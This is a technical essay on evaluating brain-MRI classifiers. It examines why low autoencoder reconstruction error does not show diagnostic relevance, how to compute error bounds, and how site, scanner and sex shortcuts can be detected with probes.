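Gorriz and colleagues say that their autoencoders preserve gray matter. They also take the low MSE as evidence that the features contain "diagnostically relevant" anatomy and are sensitive to diagnosis. The low MSE does not justify this second conclusion, because it was low in every group and a large error confined to the hippocampi would barely change it.

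They also offer the training losses as evidence. The loss was slightly higher when the autoencoder learned to reconstruct normal brains along with either Alzheimer's brains or those of people with progressing impairment, and lower when the second group had stable impairment. They take this to mean that the autoencoder responds to differences between the groups. But after balancing, the Alzheimer's comparison had about 376 scans, the progressing-impairment comparison 298 and the stable-impairment comparison 460. Training lasted at most ten passes through the data, so the autoencoder got the most updates in the stable-impairment comparison, which could lower its loss even if diagnosis had no effect.

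Features can also carry diagnostic information without a low reconstruction error. In an appendix to *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz used an autoencoder that reduced each brain to eight numbers. Its MSE was 0.048, nearly five times the 0.01 threshold, although the two figures may not be on the same intensity scale. Each of the eight numbers still predicted Alzheimer's disease better than chance. Researchers therefore have to test features against the diagnosis to find out whether they are diagnostically relevant.

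### A bound on the error of one feature

Gorriz took 188 normal people and 188 with Alzheimer's from ADNI and divided them into a development group of 282 and an audit group of 94, both balanced. He trained the autoencoder on the development scans without using their diagnoses, then froze it. He then fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to each of the eight features separately. The error rates ranged from 0.277 to 0.348 in the development group, so he could classify 65% to 72% of the people correctly from a single number. In the audit group, they ranged from 0.277 to 0.362.

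An error rate from a small group may be low by chance. Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?*, therefore proposed adding a safety margin to the observed error. The total must be below 0.5 before they accept that two balanced groups differ. In one of their simulations, the true accuracy was about 90%, but laboratories with 20 samples each tended to find either more than 95% or around 85%. The problem is worse when a population contains several subgroups, because a small training set may represent a subgroup poorly.

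The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

upper bound = observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of people and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Gorriz used δ = 0.05. With 282 people the margin is √(2.996 / 564) = 0.073. The first feature had an error of 0.287, so its bound is

0.287 + 0.073 = 0.360

All eight features had bounds below 0.5, between 0.349 and 0.420.

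The same formula gives the number of people needed to bring the bound below 0.5:

n > ln(1/δ) / (2 × (0.5 − observed error)²)

An observed error of 0.287 requires 34 people, while one of 0.45 requires 600. In repeated random subsamples, Gorriz found that 50 people were enough for seven of the features and 100 for the eighth. These figures count only the people used to fit the classifier. He did not retrain the autoencoder on the smaller groups, so the figures do not show how many scans it takes to learn such features.

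### Why eight features get a worse bound than one

Gorriz also calculated a PAC-Bayes bound, which penalizes classifier complexity. The table compares the first feature, the weakest feature and all eight together.

| Features used | Development error | Audit error | Hoeffding bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.287 | 0.330 | 0.360 | 0.435 |
| Eighth (weakest) | 0.348 | 0.330 | 0.420 | 0.499 |
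| All eight | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.349 | 0.530 |

Using all eight features gave one of the lowest error rates but the only PAC-Bayes bound above 0.5.

The method considers a whole distribution of classifiers. Before seeing the data, the researcher sets a broad *prior* distribution over the classifier's weights. After fitting, a narrow *posterior* distribution surrounds the fitted weights. The bound applies to the average error of classifiers drawn at random from the posterior:

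upper bound = average observed error + √((KL + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. Gorriz gave each weight a prior with a standard deviation of 4 and a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.1. Narrowing the distribution this much adds about ln(4/0.1) − 0.5 = 3.2 to the divergence for each weight, even if the fitted weight is close to zero.

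A classifier with one feature has two weights, a slope and an intercept, so its KL is about 6.4. With eight features there are nine weights, and the KL is 28.9. For 282 people the margins are

- one feature: √((6.4 + 6.5) / 564) = 0.151
- eight features: √((28.9 + 6.5) / 564) = 0.251

Adding the average observed errors of 0.284 for the first feature and 0.279 for all eight gives 0.435 and 0.530.

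The higher bound therefore comes almost entirely from the number of weights, but it also depends on the researcher's settings. The prior must be independent of the data, but the theorem allows any posterior, including a wider one. With a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, the KL for eight features would fall to about 14.5 and the margin to 0.193. The bound would be 0.472 if the average error stayed at 0.279, though the error would probably rise somewhat. A PAC-Bayes bound above 0.5 means this calculation could not rule out guessing, and it is not evidence that the eight features are useless.

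### Fitting and testing on the same people

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the researcher fixed the classifier before seeing the people used to test it. Gorriz fitted each classifier to the development group and measured its error on that same group. He warns that the Hoeffding bound is not guaranteed to hold here. Fitting selects the cut-off that suits these people, so the observed error is too low.

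A Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) bound allows for this by holding for every possible linear classifier at once, whichever one the data favor:

upper bound = observed error + √((8/n) × (d × ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)))

e is the base of natural logarithms, and d, which measures how flexible the set of classifiers is, equals 2 for a single feature. Gorriz reports bounds between 0.958 and 1 for the single features, but the formula gives 0.985 for the best of them, so 0.958 may be a misprint. An error rate can't exceed 1, so these bounds are almost uninformative. Even for the best feature, with an observed error of 0.277, the bound would fall below 0.5 only with about 3,700 people.

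Gorriz fitted the classifiers without the audit group, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. The margin for 94 people is 0.126, which gives a bound of 0.330 + 0.126 = 0.456 for the first feature and 0.413 for all eight together. Each single feature's bound is below 0.5 when considered separately. A claim about all eight single features at once needs a stricter δ of 0.05/8, which raises the margin to 0.164 and leaves five bounds below 0.5. Separate test data support a useful conclusion where the VC bound does not, and they show no disadvantage from combining the features.

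Gorriz also shuffled the diagnoses while keeping the features fixed. The average Hoeffding bound for each feature rose to between 0.553 and 0.557. Subtracting the margin of 0.073 leaves an observed error of about 0.48, slightly below 0.5 because the classifiers could still fit chance patterns in the shuffled labels. The true diagnoses gave much lower errors, so the association between features and diagnosis is very unlikely to be due to chance. He did not repeat the PAC-Bayes calculation with shuffled labels.

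### Site, scanner and the cause of a low error

Neither Gorriz study reports controlling for hospital or scanner manufacturer. The study of 818 people included only scans from 1.5-tesla scanners, which removes one difference between machines but leaves the others. Age did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers did not adjust for sex, and men made up 52% of the normal group but 62% of those with stable impairment and 65% of those with progressing impairment. Men have larger heads on average, so a feature that measured only head size could help separate the impaired groups from the normal group. The Alzheimer's group was 53% male, so sex is less likely to explain its separation from the normal group.

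Site could still explain the Alzheimer's results. In the ADNI scans from which Tinauer and colleagues drew their sample, a rule based only on site and manufacturer would have classified about 70% of each group correctly. Gorriz's single features classified 65% to 72% correctly. His sample was different, so the rule might do worse on it, but accuracy in this range does not rule out site as the cue. Testing on the audit group does not rule it out either, because he drew that group from the same collection as the development group. He lists testing on left-out sites as future work.

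Statistical adjustment for site helps but may not be enough. Wiegert and colleagues adjusted the features for scanning center within each country, but when they applied their German reference values to the British scans, the median distance from the healthy average was 44, which they judged unrealistically high. They had to estimate new reference values from healthy British participants.

They also trained classifiers on age, sex and similar background variables alone, to see what the brain features added. For the heaviest drinkers in the British data, the AUC was 0.68 with the background variables alone and 0.72 with the brain features included. For severe anxiety, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was slightly higher without the brain features, 65% against 62%, in the supplement's fold-by-fold results. If a bound only has to exceed 0.5, everything that age and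 sex can predict would be attributed to the features.

Even a valid and very low error bound does not show which cue a classifier uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans from two scanners, the rule "scanner A means Alzheimer's" has an error of 0.10, and the rule based on hippocampal volume has an error of 0.20. If the researcher fixed both rules in advance, the Hoeffding margin is 0.039, which gives bounds of 0.139 for the scanner rule and 0.239 for the hippocampal rule. Both bounds are valid for new people from the same mix of patients and scanners, yet the shortcut has the lower one. Gorriz acknowledges that all his bounds assume such a common population, so these two may not hold in another hospital.

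## Why good reconstruction does not show that the diagnosis rests on disease

A classifier that relies on the scanner and one that relies on anatomy can both have a valid error bound and a low reconstruction error. The argument from reconstruction assumes that a network that encodes anatomy will use it to diagnose. This can be false even when the encoder and decoder work perfectly.

### Two heads on the same encoder

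Suppose an encoder turns each brain scan into two numbers. One measures atrophy, the loss of brain tissue, and the other depends on the scanner. A decoder reconstructs the scans well from both numbers. The training set has equal numbers of patients and controls, with 90% of the patients scanned on machine A and 90% of the controls on machine B. One researcher attaches a classification head that uses only the scanner value, and another attaches one that uses only atrophy. The table also includes a head that combines both values to maximize accuracy on the training data.

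| What the head uses | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy where machines are assigned regardless of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner value | 90% | 50% |
| Atrophy value | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 91% | 58% |

The reconstruction error is identical in all three cases, because the decoder works from the two numbers and the head has no effect on it. (The last row assumes that atrophy follows a bell curve of the same width in patients and controls, and that within each group it is unrelated to the machine.)

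Ordinary training would favor the combined head because it makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, where it scores about one point higher than a head that uses the scanner value alone. But in a hospital that assigns scanners regardless of diagnosis, the combined head scores 17 points lower than a head that uses atrophy alone.

Joint training doesn't remove the problem, because the reconstruction loss favors an encoder that keeps both numbers, whichever one the head uses. A good reconstruction does show that the encoder hasn't discarded everything except the scanner value. But a classifier can keep plenty of anatomical information and still base most of its diagnoses on the scanner value.

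### What reconstruction rewards

Unlike the invented encoder, a real one may not keep atrophy as a separate number, because squared error favors features that explain more pixel variance, whether or not they matter medically. A faint scanner offset could therefore add more to the squared error than a large error in both hippocampi.

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, worked out the consequences for the simplest form of joint training, with a linear encoder V, head W and decoder Z:

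loss = ‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²

X contains the images, Y contains the labels, and VᵀX is the representation. The first term is the classification error and the second is the reconstruction error. When λ is close to zero, the best solution is ordinary least squares, which predicts the labels as well as a linear model can. As λ grows, the solution moves continuously toward PCA, which does not use the labels. The choice of λ affects the solution unless the patterns that separate the labels are also the main patterns of variation in the images, a condition that the researchers say is never met in practice.

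Suppose, for example, that the representation can hold only one number, and the scans vary in two unrelated ways. Overall brightness has a variance of 10 and is unrelated to the diagnosis. Atrophy has a variance of 1. The labels also have a variance of 1, and atrophy explains half of it. Encoding atrophy lowers the loss by 0.5 + λ, while encoding brightness lowers it by 10λ. Once λ exceeds 0.5/9, or about 0.056, the best encoder keeps brightness and discards atrophy, which improves reconstruction but reduces diagnosis to chance.

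Balestriero and LeCun also tested the idea on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. They used PCA to split the images into components and trained a classifier on only some of them. It was 45% accurate with the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% accurate with the bottom components, which explain 20% and overlap slightly with the top ones. The components that contribute least to reconstruction were therefore more useful for recognizing objects. But the top components still did far better than guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time, so "uninformative" in the paper's title is too strong.

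Autoencoders also learn the low-variance components last. In the experiments, the high-variance components appeared early in training and the others exponentially more slowly, so the reconstructions looked good long before the encoder had captured the most useful details. Gorriz and colleagues trained their gray-matter autoencoders for at most ten passes through the data, so a low reconstruction error may come mostly from the broad patterns that all methods learn first.

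The most direct evidence against using reconstruction error as a test comes from pairs of autoencoders trained on ten categories of photographs. The networks in each pair had the same design and settings, but one was also trained with a classification head. Their reconstruction errors were the same on training and test images, yet for a given error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did not remove this difference. A large representation can hold both the broad patterns and the details that separate the categories, and those details barely affect the error.

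### Tests on medical images

Reconstruction and classification may conflict less for brain scans than for photographs. Balestriero and LeCun found much less conflict for images without backgrounds, and more when there were many categories. A skull-stripped scan shows the brain on plain black, and there are only two possible diagnoses.

On brain MRI, reconstruction can be a good way to train an encoder. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues, 2026) compared masked autoencoders, which reconstruct the voxels of hidden parts of a scan, with JEPA, which predicts the features of those parts. The encoders were trained on 58,781 scans from 8,769 people. With frozen encoders, the masked autoencoder had an AUC of 0.914 for separating people with Alzheimer's disease from controls in ADNI, against 0.680 for JEPA. It was also ahead in the other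 six comparisons, which covered mild cognitive impairment, brain tumors and autism. JEPA should have had an advantage if reconstruction wasted the encoder's capacity on irrelevant detail.

The two methods used different image sizes and learning rates, which may have affected the gap. ADNI also supplied scans for both pretraining and testing, although from different people. The comparison shows that the masked autoencoder's features contain more usable information about the diagnosis, but some of this could be information about the site, a possibility Ergün and colleagues did not test.

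The silhouette score measures how well the features separate into diagnostic groups. It is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The masked autoencoder's features scored 0.008, so the diagnosis accounted for very little of the overall variation between scans, even though a trained classifier could predict it well from those features. This fits Balestriero and LeCun's account, in which useful information can occupy a small part of the representation.

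The "reconstruction paradox" in knee X-rays is milder than its name suggests. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Knee Osteoarthritis*, the best masked autoencoder reached a balanced accuracy of 0.609 after fine-tuning on 10% of the labels, compared with 0.618 for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. With frozen encoders, the masked autoencoder was slightly ahead, at 0.405 against 0.381. Guessing among the five grades would score 0.2. Learning to reconstruct knees in detail therefore brought little advantage over pretraining on photographs, but the features were of some use for diagnosis.

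Even a large brain tumor may not stand out in an autoencoder's features. In *A Study of Representational Properties of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Das, Palla and colleagues (2022) trained several networks on healthy scans and plotted their features for healthy people and tumor patients. The two groups were thoroughly mixed in the features of a variational autoencoder. Glow, a network that can recover its input exactly from its features, separated them better, but they still overlapped considerably. The tumor scans came from a different collection than the healthy ones, so even this partial separation could reflect the source of the scans. Two-dimensional plots can also miss information that a trained probe would find.

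### Scanner traces in the copy

A faithful copy of a scan also includes the scanner's effects on the image. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), Rahbar measured how coarse a copy can be and still identify the site. He shrank scans from ABIDE, a collection of brain MRI from people with and without autism, to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels. He could still predict which of six sites had produced each scan with a score of 0.95, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The same images predicted sex with a score of only 0.33 and explained 7% of the variation in age.

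Each voxel in these images is almost 14 mm across. A decoder that gets the average brightness right in blocks of that size will usually reproduce enough information to identify the site, even if it blurs smaller details. Rahbar did not remove the skull or correct uneven brightness, so the score might be lower for fully preprocessed scans. Sites also differ in the people they scanned, but adjusting the features of larger networks for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result.

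Untrained networks predicted site about as well as pretrained ones, so finding site information in an encoder is not evidence that training put it there. It does mean that almost any head can use the information, and that a low reconstruction error gives no reason to think the encoder has removed it.

Site effects also appear in models of brain activity. BrainLM learned from functional MRI by filling in masked parts of recordings. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that BrainLM's features cluster by site in ADHD-200, a collection of scans from people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One of three Peking batches formed a distinct cluster. All three came from identical scanners with the same settings, so a list of scanner models would not have revealed this difference.

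One response is to remove site information from the features after training. Rahbar found that this had little effect on classification at new sites but made segmentation worse, which suggests that some features carry information about both site and anatomy.

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) offer another reason why removal may not help. They tested eight frozen encoders on 17 brain MRI data sets. Their main task was to recognize the type of MRI, such as T1 or FLAIR, because few of the data sets share diagnoses. Probes could do this within every data set, but for most encoders, a probe trained on 16 data sets failed on the remaining one.

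Subtracting each data set's own average from its features did not solve the problem, so the features differed by more than a fixed shift. The features that distinguished one type of MRI from another differed between data sets. A probe could therefore use genuine image content and still fail on new data. None of the four methods of removing the data-set signal improved transfer for this task. The two encoders that transferred well had been pretrained on many organs and kinds of scan, and neither relied on simple image reconstruction. Luu and Tuchinov found a similar cause of failure when they predicted sex, but they did not test diagnoses.

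### Shortcuts without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) show in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that training without labels can produce features that later classifiers use as shortcuts. So an autoencoder trained without diagnoses isn't necessarily a safer starting point than a network trained to diagnose, even though it can't link a scanner to a disease during that training.

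A classifier was trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using features from PubMedCLIP, an encoder that had learned to match medical images with captions. The COVID-negative images came from a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and a smaller one on GitHub, which also supplied all the positive images. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images. The classifier labeled every NIH negative correctly but misclassified 40% of the GitHub negatives as positive. The test set contained only 25 GitHub negatives, so that percentage is imprecise, but the difference between the sources is large.

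To find the reason, the researchers used an existing version of relevance propagation that divides the similarity between two images' representations among pairs of image regions. For the COVID-positive X-rays they examined, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images. PubMedCLIP already produced similar representations for these X-rays before anyone trained a COVID classifier, so any classifier built on its features could also rely on the text.

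The shortcut an encoder used depended on its training method as well as the data. On photographs of fish, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match altered versions of the same image, responded mainly to the people holding the fish. When the researchers kept only images with people in them and rebalanced the categories, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A supervised network's accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%. On photographs of trucks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself, whereas the original CLIP used a printed logo.

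None of these encoders learned by reconstruction. The study's closest test involves a defect detector for factory products that, like MSE, uses squared differences between pixels. It flags images that differ too much from those of intact products. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths away fine noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26% because it had relied partly on that noise. Blurring the images first largely prevented this increase. This is evidence that using squared pixel differences can make a system sensitive to irrelevant detail, but it is not a direct test of medical autoencoders.

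### Masking and weighted losses

Masking is a reasonable reply to the argument about pixel variance, because the network can no longer succeed by copying its input. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear model, masking made the features more useful for classifying CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For handwritten Arabic digits, where the features learned for reconstruction already suited classification well, masking patches larger than a single pixel made them less useful. The best patch size varied between data sets and is hard to choose without knowing the classification task. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that adding Gaussian noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel, makes no difference to classification in this model.

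Ergün and colleagues' good results show that masking can work on brain scans, but masking does not particularly protect against scanner cues. If a scanner changes the contrast of the whole image, the change appears in the visible patches, and encoding it helps the decoder fill in every hidden patch. A small lesion that lies entirely inside one hidden patch provides no such help. Masking can therefore reward an encoder more for keeping the scanner cue than for keeping information about the disease.

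Another reply is to change what the loss rewards. The segmentation-guided loss described earlier improves the anatomy in the copy, which could reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. In the two-head example, suppose such a loss made the atrophy value precise enough to classify 85% of people correctly on its own, up from 75%. The combined head that does best on the training data would then score 93% on that data and 74% in the hospital that assigns machines regardless of diagnosis. The 74% is up from 58%, but it is still 11 points worse than atrophy alone. Neither the reconstruction error nor the segmentation quality would show this gap.

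Ergün and colleagues instead added a loss that compares fine detail in the scan and its reconstruction. After fine-tuning, the AUC for Alzheimer's disease in ADNI was 0.945, compared with 0.866 for the ordinary masked autoencoder. Most of this gain came from one of the five test groups, in which the ordinary autoencoder had an unusually low AUC of 0.616. Across the other four groups, the average AUC rose only from 0.929 to 0.945.

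With frozen encoders, the added loss raised the AUC for Alzheimer's disease from 0.914 to 0.922 but lowered it for mild cognitive impairment from 0.757 to 0.747. The gain was larger for separating low-grade from high-grade brain tumors, where the AUC rose from 0.761 to 0.805. The researchers suggest that this is because tumors have sharper borders and more varied texture. Since images from different scanners also differ in sharpness and noise, the same loss could preserve information about which scanner was used.

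### Letting reconstruction decide the diagnosis

The strongest reply removes the separate classification head and uses the reconstruction itself to decide the diagnosis. A *generative classifier* learns what the images in each class look like and asks which class makes a new image most probable. It chooses the class y with the largest value of

p(x | y) × p(y)

where p(x | y) is the probability of image x in class y, and p(y) is how common the class is. For images, researchers can do this with a diffusion model that receives the class as an extra input. They add noise to a scan, let the model remove it once under the assumption "healthy" and once under "diseased", and compare the errors. Averaging over many amounts of noise gives a more reliable answer. If the classes are equally common, the one with the lower error wins.

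Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are less likely to rely on shortcuts. An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a shortcut separates most of the training examples, whereas a generative one still has to model the rest of the image. For their medical test, they used Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides with and without tumor, training on slides from three hospitals and testing on slides from a fourth. The generative classifier was 90.8% accurate at the fourth hospital, compared with 78.3% for an ordinary one. On held-out images from the training hospitals, the difference was smaller, 98.3% compared with 95.2%.

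An experiment on detecting toxic online comments is especially relevant to autoencoders. The possible shortcuts included mentions of particular groups of people. Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network in three ways and measured each version's accuracy on the group of comments where it did worst.

| Training task | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
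| Predict the label and model the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Model the text separately for each label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The second row corresponds to joint training with a decoder. Modeling the whole input did not reduce reliance on shortcuts when a separate prediction task made the decision. Making the model of the input depend on the label did reduce it, but also lowered overall accuracy by more than 11 points. This is one experiment on text, so reconstruction could still help an image classifier, but the result is direct evidence against assuming that it will.

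Generative classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. A perfect generative model of the two-head training data would learn that patients usually come from machine A, so it would make a scan from A more probable under "patient". Combining the two cues by the formula above would then give exactly the combined head in the first table, which is 91% accurate on the training data and 58% accurate where machines are unrelated to diagnosis. Any advantage generative classifiers have in practice must therefore come from how they learn from limited data or how they fall short of a perfect model.

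Li and colleagues simulated data with a true cue, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and many irrelevant features. When the true cue varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they made the true cue four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary data and where the shortcut failed. Even then, the true cue alone could classify about 95% of cases correctly. Atrophy overlaps much more between patients and healthy people, so the simulation gives little reason to expect a generative classifier to have an advantage in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

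In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. At each noise level, their classifier picks the class with the lower reconstruction error, and its final answer is the class picked most often. On X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs, diffusion classifiers trained or fine-tuned on medical images were 84.5% to 86.1% accurate, while the best ordinary network reached 91.6%. For melanoma, the best diffusion classifier was 94.8% accurate and the best ordinary network 95.9%. Classifying one image took 3.72 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, because the model had to remove noise 501 times for each class.

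Favero and colleagues split each data set at random, so the training and test images came from the same sources. A classifier that relied on cues from the hospital or the camera could therefore have done well on the test images too, and the accuracy figures cannot show whether the diffusion models relied on these cues less than the ordinary networks did.

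## Using other prediction tasks to test for shortcuts

Reconstruction error mixes together everything in the scan, so results are easier to interpret when the auxiliary task is instead to predict one property, such as the volume of the hippocampus or which scanner took the image. Researchers usually do this by training a probe on the classifier's frozen features. They can also add the prediction task while training the classifier and see how its diagnoses change, which gives better evidence about shortcuts but takes far more computation.

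### Choosing what to predict

If an Alzheimer's classifier has learned the disease, its features should predict hippocampal volume. Memory test scores are another reasonable target because they reflect how far dementia has progressed. For a multiple sclerosis classifier, the features should predict how much of the brain the lesions occupy. A classifier should not need to encode the hospital, the scanner or the patient's race. Before training any probes, researchers should list which variables the features should predict and which they should not need to encode, since with enough variables to choose from, some will give the result the researchers hoped for.

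Some quantities, such as sex and age, fit neither list because whether a classifier should use them depends on its purpose. Parkinson's disease, for example, is more common in men and tends to start earlier in them.

Probe results can also be misleading for any quantity related to the diagnosis. In the earlier example of 1,000 brain scans, 90% of the Alzheimer's scans came from scanner A and 90% of the healthy ones from scanner B. Suppose a classifier's features encode only which scanner was used. Patients average 21 points on a 30-point memory test and healthy people average 29, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A probe trained to predict test scores from these features would predict 21.8 points for everyone scanned on A and 28.2 for everyone scanned on B. It would explain about half the variance in the scores without any information about the brain.

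A probe can also predict the scanner from features that contain only information about the disease. Suppose the only feature is hippocampal volume, which classifies 80% of the scans correctly. A probe could identify the correct scanner for 74% of the scans (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) by predicting the diagnosis and then guessing the scanner most often used for people with that diagnosis. Training and testing the probe separately on patients and on healthy people removes both effects, provided that test scores and hippocampal volumes don't differ between scanners within each group.

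### Running the probe

The researcher freezes the classifier, trains the probe on the features that reach the classifier's head from some patients' scans, and tests it on scans from other patients. If possible, the classifier should not have been trained on either set of scans. If the groups the probe predicts differ in size, the researcher should report balanced accuracy or AUC as well as accuracy.

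The probe's score means little without comparisons. Always guessing the most common answer gives the score a useful probe has to beat. Shuffling the targets among patients and retraining the probe many times shows how high it can score by chance. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much information about the target gets through random filters. A network trained directly on the target shows roughly how much of that information the scans contain.

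Rahbar found that untrained networks predict the scanning site about as well as pretrained ones, and also recommends running the probe on the raw image. Papers on large pretrained brain models often omit the untrained network, the raw image or both. For example, the Brain-JEPA paper compares the model's probes with those of BrainLM but not with those of an untrained copy of Brain-JEPA.

These comparisons changed the interpretation of a well-known result. An earlier study had predicted patients' race from the features of chest X-ray classifiers and concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, questioned this inference and ran the same probe on encoders with different training. The journal version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected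 characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, gives these AUCs for telling each group from the others:

| Training of the encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, but its features predicted race as well as the disease classifiers' features did. The probe's score is therefore not evidence that learning to detect disease made the encoder pick up race. A network trained on disease, sex and race together had an average AUC about 0.17 higher for race, so the X-rays contained much more information about race than the probe recovered from the disease classifier.

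Glocker and colleagues add that even a high score on the probe would not show that the classifier uses race. They compare the probe to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

A failed probe can be more informative if the classification head is linear. The head's disease score, before conversion to a probability, is then a weighted sum of the features, so it is already a linear probe for hippocampal volume. If the score has a correlation of r with volume, the best linear probe must explain at least r² of the variance in volume. If the best probe explains only 4%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.2 in magnitude, which would be a bad sign for a classifier that supposedly measures shrinkage of the hippocampus. The researcher needs enough patients to get close to the best probe, and should train a network directly on volume to confirm that volume can be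 measured well from the scans.

Probes rarely fail to find demographic information in a classifier's features. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the features of chest X-ray, eye and skin classifiers all contained significant information about age, race and sex. The features can contain this information even when doctors can't see it in the image. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear probe with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and reports that the features held more demographic information than the radiologists could read from the images.

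### A Parkinson's classifier that encodes the hospital

In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues used 1,880 brain scans from 41 centers, 867 of them from people with Parkinson's disease. They trained a network to detect the disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new linear layer for each quantity they wanted to predict.

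| Target | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (original classifier) | 2 | 74% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Site | 41 | 71% |

These figures are less similar than they look. Men made up 262 of the 402 people in the test set, so a probe that always predicted "male" would be 65% accurate. The sex probe correctly classified 92% of the men but only 45% of the women, for a balanced accuracy of 68.5%, which is modest evidence that the features encode sex.

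The site and scanner results are much stronger because there were so many possible answers. The site probe correctly identified about 20 of the 41 sites. But the sites differed greatly in size, and the paper doesn't say how accurate a probe would be if it always named the largest one. The researchers also didn't run the probe on an untrained encoder, which might have predicted site just as well.

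A companion study by the same group, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023), provides one of the missing comparisons. The group trained the same kind of network to predict site directly from the same 1,880 scans, and it was 85% accurate. The Parkinson's classifier had therefore kept much of the site information in the scans, although nobody had trained it to do so.

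The companion study also tested two ways of removing site information. One adjusts the brightness values of every scan to match those of a reference brain, and this left the accuracy at 85%. The other replaces brightness values with a deformation map, which records how much software had to stretch or shrink each spot in the brain to fit a template. A network trained on these maps still identified the site with 54% accuracy.

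A classifier that uses only brain shape can therefore still identify the scanning site, partly because the centers scanned different people. The network trained on deformation maps relied on areas that change with age, such as the ventricles, and identified the site for 60% of people aged 60 or over but only 36% of younger people. These areas are also hard for the software to align, so some of the information about the site may come from alignment errors.

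As a control, Souza and colleagues randomly assigned the scans to ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the chance level. This is good evidence against a fault in the test procedure. But the artificial sites were all the same size, so 10% is not the right baseline for the 41 real sites, which varied greatly in size. Shuffling the real site labels would have provided a suitable baseline.

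The companion study acknowledges that it did not show any classifier using these differences as a shortcut. Souza, Winder and colleagues tried to show this with a mediation analysis, which splits the association between the true and predicted diagnosis into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the site or scanner predicted by the probe. The two parts were almost equal for site (1.490 direct and 1.499 indirect), but the indirect part was smaller for scanner (2.003 direct and 0.728 indirect). They did not run the analysis for sex, which was unrelated to the diagnosis in their data.

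A classifier that used only anatomy could produce the same pattern. One source, the OASIS collection, supplied only healthy people. A probe predicting site from purely anatomical features would tend to assign healthy-looking brains to OASIS, and the classifier would label the same brains healthy. The predicted site would then be associated with the predicted diagnosis without affecting it. The analysis is therefore compatible with a site shortcut but does not establish one.

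### Sex and race in Alzheimer's scans

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) changed the training data instead of probing a finished classifier. They first showed that skull-stripped scans contain information about sex and race that a classifier could use as a shortcut. Networks trained to predict sex from scans in three collections had F1 scores of around 0.9. (F1 combines the share of a group's members that the network identifies with the share of its predictions of that group that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) For race, F1 was at least 0.97 for White people and between 0.77 and 0.93 for Black people, though the scores for Black people are imprecise because the test sets contained only 17 to 39 of them.

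The researchers then built training sets from ADNI in which most of the people with Alzheimer's disease were of one sex and most of the healthy people were of the other. The test set had the opposite pattern, so a classifier that relied on sex would do well in training and badly on the test. Performance did fall compared with classifiers trained and tested on similar proportions, and it fell more for people with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. The drop was smaller when the researchers biased the data by race, but there were too few Black patients to create a strong imbalance.

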